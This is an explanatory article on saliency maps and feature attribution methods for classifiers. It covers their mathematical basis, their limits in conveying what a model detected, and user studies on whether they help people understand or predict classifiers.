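# Saliency maps, language explanations and whether people understand a classifier

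## What is a feature attribution, and what gap does it leave?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Modern classifiers learn to do this from examples, and what they learn is stored as many numbers that nobody wrote and even specialists struggle to interpret. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to give people a usable account of why such a program gave a particular answer.

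A feature attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel, a region or a word) a number measuring how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map displays these numbers over the input, as a heatmap on a photograph or as coloured words in a text. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, reports that feature attributions are the most common kind of explanation for image classifiers. Critics object that a saliency map shows which parts mattered but not what the classifier detected there, and some researchers now try to supply that information in words.

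### A classifier small enough to explain

A classifier receives an input as features, such as the words in a text or the brightness of each pixel in an image. It uses the features to compute a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. With only two categories, it can use a single score that is positive for one and negative for the other.

Suppose a sentiment classifier has weights for only three words, +2.0 for "superb", −1.5 for "slow" and +0.1 for "film", and scores a review by adding the weights of the words that occur in it. The review "A superb film, if slow" scores 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns a score $s$ into a probability, here about 65% positive. Each word's attribution is its term in the sum. Deleting "superb" lowers the score by exactly 2.0, to −1.4, or about 20% positive. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point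 out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that engineers have long debugged linear models this way, multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and looking at the products.

Even here there is a choice that the numbers do not show. The terms above compare the review with an empty one, which scores zero. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the general form of an additive attribution,

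$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $\phi_0$ is a reference output. The reference may be the output for a blank input, such as an empty string, or the model's average output. With the average as reference, and features that vary independently, a word's attribution in a linear model becomes its weight times the difference between its value in this review and its average value. If 5% of reviews contain "superb", 10% "slow" and 80% "film", the two references give this:

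| | Share of reviews (assumed) | Compared with an empty review | Compared with the average review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | | 0 | 0.03 |
| superb | 5% | +2.0 | +1.90 |
| slow | 10% | −1.5 | −1.35 |
| film | 80% | +0.1 | +0.02 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 0.60 |

"Film" loses most of its credit in the last column because nearly every review contains it. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only coloured words cannot tell which measure the colours show.

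### When the score is not a sum

In a neural network, the effect of "superb" depends on its neighbours ("hardly superb"), so the word has no fixed contribution to read off. Someone has to decide how to divide the credit among the words, and attribution methods differ mainly in that decision.

The oldest approach takes the gradient of the score with respect to each feature, meaning how fast the score would change if one nudged that feature slightly. Gradients are the natural stand-in for a linear model's weights, but they can miss a feature entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example: an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although it is the only feature and made all the difference. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a baseline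 input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, one half, by the distance travelled, 2, gives $x$ the full credit of 1. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture.

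Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works inside the network rather than on the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps something like fur or a wheel rim, appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer, where the patterns are closest to things like object parts. It first gives every channel a weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over the channel's grid, and then adds up the weighted channels:

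$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A^k$ is channel $k$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time), and software stretches it over the photograph. Because the map sums the channels, it doesn't show which of them made a given spot bright.

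Perturbation methods leave the inside of the model alone. They change the input and watch the output. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes random words from a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and runs the classifier on each damaged version $z$. It then fits a small linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

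where $z'$ lists which parts survived and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The fitted weights are the attributions, and a cap on their number keeps the list short. In effect LIME builds a three-word classifier that imitates the big one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It can credit only parts that are either present or absent, though. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a rule that no combination of missing patches will explain.

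SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the expected score moves at each step. Since the movement can depend on the order, average over all orders:

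$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. With many features there are too many subsets to evaluate, so programs estimate the sum from samples. Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable: the attributions sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows.

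That does not settle the matter. Take a model whose output is the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. The Shapley calculation gives each input one half, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Uniqueness in SHAP also depends on how one defines an unknown feature. One can replace it with values drawn at random from other inputs, or only with values that fit the features already revealed, and the two methods generally agree only if the features are independent.

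Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey 105 works and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, which they ask researchers to report with the heatmap. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A decision therefore has no single saliency map, because the map depends on the method and the reference used.

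### The semantic gap

What an attribution leaves out is called the semantic gap, a term from image search. In December 2000, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed 200 references on finding pictures by their content in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*. They blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise this gap, which they defined as a "lack of coincidence" between what a program can extract from visual data and what the same data mean to a particular user in a particular situation. In one of their examples, a program matches pictures that share certain shades of blue in the upper part. This finds outdoor scenes quite well, but the program does not identify sky, and a person looking for a picture of a regatta does not want just any picture with blue at the top.

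Two parts of that definition carry over well. The gap lies between data and a person, so it can be wide for one user and narrow for another. It also isn't limited to pictures. The lecture page *Multimedia Semantics* repeats the definition and adds that the gap exists in all media, including text.

XAI writers adopted the phrase through work on a related problem, explaining a decision by showing similar past cases. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes this approach as long hampered by the semantic gap, because cases with similar feature vectors may not seem similar to people. According to the paper, learned features had narrowed that gap but left a "meaning gap", in which the retrieved cases tend to have the right label but don't resemble the query in any way people would recognise.

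For attributions, the semantic gap is the difference between scores on parts of an input and what a person needs to know to understand the decision, which is what the classifier detected and why it counted. The size of the gap depends on the parts. A score of +2.0 on "superb" needs little explanation because the reader knows what the word means. A score on the pixel in row 112, column 40 means nothing by itself, so the viewer has to work out what object the bright pixels form and then guess which of its properties was relevant. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, calls this work of assigning meaning the "interpretation gap" and notes that it is much larger for sensor readings or biological sequences than for photographs. *ConEx* (2026) makes the same complaint about missing concepts, so the problem was still open three years later.

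*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also uses the term "Interpretation Gap", but for a separate problem that needs its own solution: a mismatch between the explanation and the model's actual internal processes.

### Three ways for an attribution to fail

An attribution is unfaithful if it does not reflect what produced the output. The gradient that assigned zero to the only feature is a clear example. If the problem can be fixed, it will take a better method, since rewording or recolouring the attribution will not help.

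An attribution can also be faithful but uninformative. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a bird's beak but does not show whether its shape, colour or texture affected the classification. A more accurate heatmap would not help, because the viewer needs a different kind of information.

Readers can also misread an attribution that contains what they need. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) found that people's impression of how important a word was could differ from the displayed score, and that bar charts reduced some of the distortion. People can also misread a good map if it answers a different question from the one they have in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" call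 for different maps, and that researchers have never agreed on which question a saliency map is supposed to answer.

Researchers often confuse these failures because they can produce the same results. In a 50-person experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), participants using saliency maps correctly identified which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result alone doesn't show whether the maps were wrong, were right but lacked this information, or were right but misunderstood.

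Sometimes a feature attribution is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone can see from the word list that this classifier is worthless outside its dataset. The attribution worked because the features were words and the only question was whether the classifier relied on sensible evidence. Plenty of useful debugging is like this, and a general argument against saliency maps has to account for it.

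### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

Most later work relies on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

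So asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. People who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was unfaithful.

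Tests of faithfulness therefore have to examine the model. A common one erases the words with the highest attributions and checks whether the output changes as expected. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that removing parts of an image may lower the score merely because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg advise asking how faithful a method is, for which model and which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

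Understanding is a property of the person, so it has to be tested on people. The most direct test measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs with the help of an explanation. (Some researchers use a second model in place of the person.) For example, the three-word classifier has no weight for "not", so it scores the review "Not superb" +2.0, about 88% positive. Someone who understands how the classifier works will predict "positive", while someone who finds its explanations sensible and assumes it reads as people do will predict "negative". Both might rate the explanations highly in a questionnaire. The simulatability test is vulnerable to label leakage, where the explanation reveals the output and a person can predict it without understanding the model.

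Other studies look at decisions people make with the model, such as whether they accept its correct predictions and reject its mistakes. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and a persuasive explanation may well encourage it. Müller separates tasks about the AI, like predicting its output or spotting its biases, from tasks about the image, where the person and the classifier work on the same problem. The distinction matters because someone can be good at predicting a classifier's output but no better at identifying birds.

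Ratings of trust or satisfaction are easier to collect than measures of performance, but they are a poor substitute. Müller cites studies in which people liked explanations that did not improve their performance, and one in which the ranking of two kinds of explanation could reverse depending on whether the researchers measured opinions or results. Automated faithfulness scores do not reliably predict usefulness either. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) suggests that beyond a certain point attributions may stop helping people, however faithful they are.

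### Explanations in words, and what their writer saw

A language explanation is a generated sentence or paragraph that purports to explain why a model gave its output. It may come from a fill-in-the-blanks template or a large language model. The two can produce similar sentences, but they are based on different evidence.

Some writers receive the attribution scores and turn them into sentences, which is called verbalisation. For the review above, the result might be "'Superb' raised the score most, and 'slow' pulled it down." Anyone who has the scores can check whether that sentence reports them correctly, a property called explainer-faithfulness. This is separate from whether the scores are faithful to the classifier, so an accurate verbalisation of a bad attribution is still a bad explanation.

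Other writers have access to the classifier's internal features. TextCAM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, examines the channels that Grad-CAM adds together. For each channel, it compares the training images that activate it most with those that activate it least, then uses CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text, to find words for the difference. This gives a writer at least some evidence about what the classifier detected at the bright spot. But the words are still inferred with another model's help, and Zhao and colleagues say only that the attributes it names "likely support" the decision.

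The remaining writers see only the input and the predicted label. Given the review and the word "positive", such a writer might produce "The reviewer found the film slow but admired it overall." This is the most natural of the sentences, but it describes a weighing-up that never took place, because the three-word classifier only added three numbers. The writer could produce the same sentence for a classifier that based its prediction on the reviewer's whole argument or for one that returned "positive" whenever a review contained the word "film". Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that when generators learn from explanations written by people, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

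## What can a saliency map not say, even when it is accurate?

A writer who receives only attribution scores can report only which parts of the input counted and how much. Critics argue that to understand a decision, a person also needs to know which property the classifier detected at a bright spot, how that part of the input related to the others, and why the evidence favoured this category over its rivals. The last point is weaker than the first, because existing attribution methods can contrast two categories, but no single map reveals the detected property.

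### Where, but not what

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how saliency maps can highlight nearly the same region even when a network uses quite different features there. In its example, a network estimates age from faces, and the maps for a small child, an adult of about thirty and a person over sixty all highlight the region around the eyes. The researchers examined the network's internal channels and traced the child's age group to large irises and round eyes, the younger adult's to the visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows, and the oldest person's largely to wrinkles and tear sacs.

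Achtibat and colleagues' other example is a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a red stripe on its head. The map was brightest on the head, but this didn't show whether the colour or the shape of the eye and stripe was decisive. It also revealed little about this bird in particular, since the maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. When they separated the channels, they found that the most relevant feature was a dotted plumage texture.

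A small calculation shows why a more accurate map would not help. Suppose two classifiers recognise zebras, and each has a texture channel that responds to stripes and a shape channel that responds to a horse-like outline. In one photograph both channels are active at the same spot, with value 1. Classifier A gives texture a weight of 0.8 and shape 0.2, and classifier B has the weights the other way round. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted channels, so the spot gets

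$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1 \quad \text{for B}.$$

The two maps are identical. Now someone paints over the stripes and leaves the outline alone, so that the texture channel drops to 0:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the spot, original photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Value after painting over the stripes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
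| Evidence lost | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A has lost most of its evidence for "zebra", while B has lost little. Both original maps were correct, but they were sums, and different terms can add up to the same sum.

The example depends on the stripes and the outline being in the same place. If the photograph showed a brown horse beside a zebra-print sofa, A's map would be brighter on the sofa and B's on the horse. Someone with well-chosen images, or who could edit images and run the classifier on them, could therefore tell the two apart. But one map isn't enough to do so, and one map is usually all a user gets. Maps of other ordinary photographs don't help much either, because stripes mostly occur on zebras.

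Researchers often infer which feature a classifier used from where the saliency map is hot. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* compares Grad-CAM maps for one benign and one malignant skin lesion and concludes that the network seems to rely mainly on differences in the border, as dermatologists do when they apply a standard checklist. But heat along the edge of a lesion would fit an irregular outline, a change of colour or contrast with the surrounding skin. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) reports that its heatmaps fell on lung tumours and takes this to "validate that the model bases its predictions on clinically relevant features". The maps support the claim that the tumour region mattered, but they don't show which of its features did.

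Interpretations of saliency maps can be hard to test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how researchers used the maps to interpret game-playing programs and found some interpretations that no obvious experiment could refute. One was that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

### What readers fill in

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that highlighting words in a text has this problem too, even though the words' meanings are familiar. They begin with psychological research on how people explain one another's actions. People ask how the actor represented the situation, what in the world caused that representation, and what else affected the outcome without passing through the actor's mind. People also compare what happened with an alternative, called the contrast case.

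The paper's running example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera caused the software to register a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car drove too fast, and an unseen bump threw it off the road. The sign and the debris are causes of the representation, the representation is "the limit is 50", and the bump is an external cause. In the contrast case, where the camera is clean, the car would have driven at 20 km/h.

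A feature attribution identifies what caused the classifier's representation, but not the representation itself. This is like telling crash investigators that a sign mattered without adding that the software had misread it. For text, the attribution usually leaves out the contrast case too. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the highlighted part includes "Mexican". One reader may think the classifier registered a country, and imagine "Best Indian" as the alternative. Another may think it registered a type of food, and imagine "Best fish". Both interpretations fit the highlight, but the two readers will expect different behaviour on the next review. Similarly, someone who sees "she" highlighted may assume that the classifier used the person's gender, when it actually used the noun that the pronoun refers to.

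Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the beliefs it produces remain consistent with further observations of the system. By that standard, a map can be a useful start, because a reader who guesses wrong can try another input and revise the guess. They analyzed what an imagined reader might conclude, but did not test their analysis on people. It shows that the missing information leaves room for error, but not how often readers make mistakes.

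### Checking whether a map fits a concept

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, turn the objection into a test of whether what a person sees in an explanation is also what it captures. If it is, the explanation has a semantic match. Some features have a clear meaning from the start. If a hospital's risk model gives a high score to systolic blood pressure, a clinician knows what received the score and can judge whether it makes sense for the patient. Single pixels lack such a meaning, so Cinà and colleagues think critics of feature attribution have generalised a problem that mainly affects images and similar data. They place text in the middle, because some words have meaning on their own and others only in context.

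For images they propose to treat the viewer's reading as a hypothesis. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog" and the map seems to pick out the tail. The test consists of two questions:

- Do all the other inputs that produce a similar map also have the tail picked out?
- Do all the inputs in which the tail is picked out produce a similar map?

A "no" to either question counts against the reading. The comparison can include other categories, so a panther's tail is fair evidence too.

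Applying this requires a definition of "similar", which is awkward when tails appear in different places. In a follow-up, *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) compare the share of the total attribution that falls inside a box around the object. A hypothesis then has the form "if A, then B", such as "if a road scene contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing". They measure how closely the explanations cluster around a case that fits the hypothesis, and how well distance from that case separates explanations that fit from those that don't.

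One experiment by Cinà and colleagues illustrates the problem of relations. They trained a network on pictures of four to nine shapes, one of them red, to judge whether the red shape was big or small compared with the others. The network was right 91.5% of the time, but the red shape received only a limited share of the SHAP attribution, and even the red, largest and smallest shapes together tended to get less than half. Since only those three shapes determine the correct answer, they concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations.

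That conclusion may not follow, because SHAP averages over many versions of the picture with parts hidden. Whenever the largest shape is hidden, the next largest takes its place and receives some attribution, so even a network that did the task perfectly would spread attribution over the other shapes. And if all the attribution had fallen on the right three shapes, the map would still not show whether the network had compared their areas, because it only assigns numbers to places in the picture, and "bigger than most of the others" is a relation between shapes.

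The hypotheses in these image experiments all concern how much attribution falls inside a box, so they also test location. Both zebra classifiers would pass a test of the hypothesis "the classifier uses the animal's body". Finding out which one uses stripes would require pictures of stripes without the outline and of the outline without stripes. With such pictures, the two questions could distinguish the classifiers, so the procedure improves on intuition. But a person still has to think of the right hypothesis first, and Cinà and colleagues add that the procedure works only if the attributions are reasonably faithful.

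### Compared with what?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks sensible because it highlights the dog's face. The map of the evidence for "transverse flute" looks almost the same. Rudin concludes that a user who knows "where the network is looking" still does not know what it is doing with that part of the image. She also objects to publishing maps only for the correct label, because a reader who never sees the flute map will trust the husky map too much.

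This example is a single image, and its maps came from an attention method, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises. But the problem can easily arise even when the scores are correct. Suppose the dog's face contributes 8 points to "husky" and its paw 4, while for "flute" they contribute 2 and 1. The classifier chooses husky, by 12 points to 3. Display software commonly rescales each map so that its brightest point has the maximum colour, and both maps then show the face at full strength and the paw at half. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also rescale their maps, and note that this hides the fact that Integrated Gradients scores add up to a meaningful total. A heatmap may therefore show only how the evidence is distributed across the image, not how much there is.

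Attribution methods can fix this part of the problem by explaining the difference between two categories' scores instead of a single score. Suppose the wheels contribute 6 points to "sports car" and 6 to "convertible", while the roof contributes 2 to "sports car" and −1 to "convertible". The wheels dominate both maps, but subtracting the second map from the first leaves 0 points for the wheels and 3 for the roof, which is the sports car's entire lead. For methods such as Integrated Gradients, this subtraction gives exactly the attribution of the score difference.

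Elisha and colleagues build a taxonomy around such choices, with two axes. The reference frame is whether an explanation covers a single category or compares it with another. Granularity is whether the category is narrow, such as "sports car", or broad, such as "car". A map of fur texture may answer "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" but be irrelevant to "Why a dog and not a cat?". Heatmaps normally come without a label stating the question, and readers can't always tell from the method's name what a map shows. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), which audited adaptations of Grad-CAM to a newer type of network, found that some plot scores for image patches while others plot attention or internal activations, and that several papers leave out steps needed to tell what the colours mean.

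To test whether contrastive maps are faithful, Elisha and colleagues blacked out the most highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the two classes. With a ResNet-50 network on the ImageNet photographs, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and Integrated Gradients 13.5. The best method, which some of the same researchers had developed, scored 25.1. Scores for questions about groups were higher, which they take as evidence that "Why a car and not a truck?" is easier to answer than a question about two similar cars. The formulas differ between the questions, so that comparison is unreliable. The experiments measured only the networks' outputs and did not test anyone's understanding.

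A labelled contrastive map tells the viewer more about which part of the image the classifier responded to, but no more about which property of that part mattered. If only the roof is bright, the classifier may have responded to its colour, its slope or simply its presence.

### When the scores themselves mislead

Everything so far assumes that the maps are accurate, but many are not. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests that any explanation of a trained model ought to pass. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

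Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized many layers, but the signs of the scores had changed completely.

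Passing means only that the map depends on the model. Grad-CAM passed, but it cannot separate the two zebra classifiers. Its maps don't have to look sensible either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared two networks that were equally good at classifying defects and found that their Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted the same quarter of the image.

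Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. Their main theorem applies to attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that are linear as well as complete (adding up to the change from the baseline). Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own. The theorem also has conditions on the setting:

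- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls when that feature increases slightly. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. Then, for every possible decision rule,

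$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves one half for each, and no rule based on the attribution can beat that trade-off.

An example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 shows why. As the feature increases from 0 to 2, one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another model's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, because both outputs end 1 above the baseline output. But a slightly larger input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The attribution correctly gives the change in output from the baseline, but it doesn't show the slope at the input.

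Without knowing more about the model, one cannot conclude from a positive score that more of the feature would raise the output, or from a zero that the feature is irrelevant for nearby inputs. The theorem does not rule out every method or every use. Gradients do describe the effect of sufficiently small changes, all the common methods work on linear models, and Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because it is not complete. One can also skip attribution and query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity to ten features more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the output cannot change too steeply.

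They also trained networks on eight standard datasets to test whether the worst-case theorem matters in practice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in nearly all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated.

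### When location is enough

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that people often want to know only which part of an image a classifier relies on. If it relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, nobody needs to know whether it responds to the label's font or its brightness, because any reliance on that corner is a fault. Rudin herself grants that maps can help show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out.

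There is good evidence for this use. Cinà and colleagues trained one question-answering model only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, and another on passages with answers spread throughout. The first sentence often received about half of the attribution in the biased model, compared with about 10% in most cases for the other, so the shares alone could distinguish the models. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray classifier and noted visible attention to image artefacts in 9% of them, although all 100 predictions were correct and would count as successes in an accuracy figure.

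This only works if the maps are faithful. The image experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues give reason for caution, because one of their tasks was detecting reliance on irrelevant features. However, they tested individual pixels, and a watermark or a sentence is a much larger target. The more serious limitation is that a map can be evidence that a classifier has a bad reason, as when it highlights the corner label, but not that it has a good one. Even if the map highlights the tumour, the classifier may be responding to the wrong property of that area. The lung cancer researchers nevertheless used their maps as evidence of good reasons.

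Another reply is that nobody should expect a map to be a full account. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximations can give real understanding, much as simplified models do in science, as long as their users respect their limits. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts part of this. It argues that such explanations can give people some understanding of a model as a subject, but do not explain why it behaves as it does. That would take an account of how the model actually produced the output, not just how it might have. The map of the zebra photograph fits at least two accounts of how it might have, "it detected stripes" and "it detected the outline". The defence therefore works for a map captioned "these regions raised the score for zebra", but not for a researcher's report, based on the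 same map, that the classifier recognises stripes.

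## Do saliency maps help people predict what a classifier will do?

A saliency map that is consistent with several explanations of how a classifier works should be a poor guide to how it will label a new image. Researchers have tested many saliency maps on people, and the maps have often helped participants notice that a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image, but have seldom helped them work out why it confuses two similar things.

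### What 68 user studies found

Müller searched the literature in February 2024 and found 68 user studies, from 52 publications, that met her conditions. The maps had to come from a real attribution method applied to a real deep neural network that classified images. The researchers also had to compare the maps with another condition, such as no explanation, and measure how well people performed a task, so studies that collected only ratings of trust or clarity were left out. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis.

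In 47 of the studies, researchers compared giving people a saliency map with giving them no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 of these studies, made it worse in 14 and made no difference in 33. The numbers add up to more than 47 because one study can have several outcomes, such as a benefit on some images and none on others. A benefit in a single condition counts as much as a consistent one, so the tally shows that failures are common but not how large the successes are.

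Whether maps helped depended largely on the task. In just over half of the studies, participants did tasks about the AI rather than the image. In these, maps helped most consistently with finding bugs and biases, both in experiments and in interviews with professional developers. They helped mostly when the network's prediction was wrong, and often made no difference or did harm when it was right. Müller cites the suggestion that people expect a network to find the same images easy as they do, and that a map can correct this impression.

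Maps rarely helped participants classify images themselves. They did not improve people's recognition of everyday objects or their estimates of the age of a face, and they usually did not help experts read medical or sonar images. Any benefits came when the classifier's prediction was correct, since a map that highlights the wrong place can mislead. In one medical study, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but led them to diagnose disease in normal images.

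But saliency maps did help people with two tasks. People learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a test after getting the maps as feedback. One kind of map helped experienced chess players choose moves, though two other kinds led them to choose worse ones by highlighting too little or too much of the board. In both tasks, people could use the information once they knew where to look.

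Müller concludes that the choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little, except when participants had to recognise an object from only the fragments a method had selected. Badly distorted maps often did no harm, which suggests that people got little from the good ones. However, 18 of the 38 studies with more than one version of the maps found differences. In one test of whether people could spot a classifier's reliance on an artefact, Grad-CAM helped, but participants with Integrated Gradients performed at chance.

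The results depended more on what the maps were compared with. Maps usually beat random guessing, though not in every condition, and they often gave no further benefit when people could already see the network's confidence. In 19 of 25 studies, people did worse with plain maps than with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. But many of those studies were designed to show the advantages of a new method, so the comparisons were not neutral.

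### Predicting a network from examples

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, one of the studies in the review, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a photograph. The network, VGG16, could recognise 20 kinds of object. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels.

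Each participant made predictions for 14 photographs. Each photograph appeared beside 12 similar ones with the network's answers. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, and half, chosen independently, saw the network's numerical scores. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so participants had to learn something general from the examples and apply it.

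Participants predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time with saliency maps and 55.1% of the time without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one extra photograph in 14. The numerical scores had no significant effect. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants did not know this, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network.

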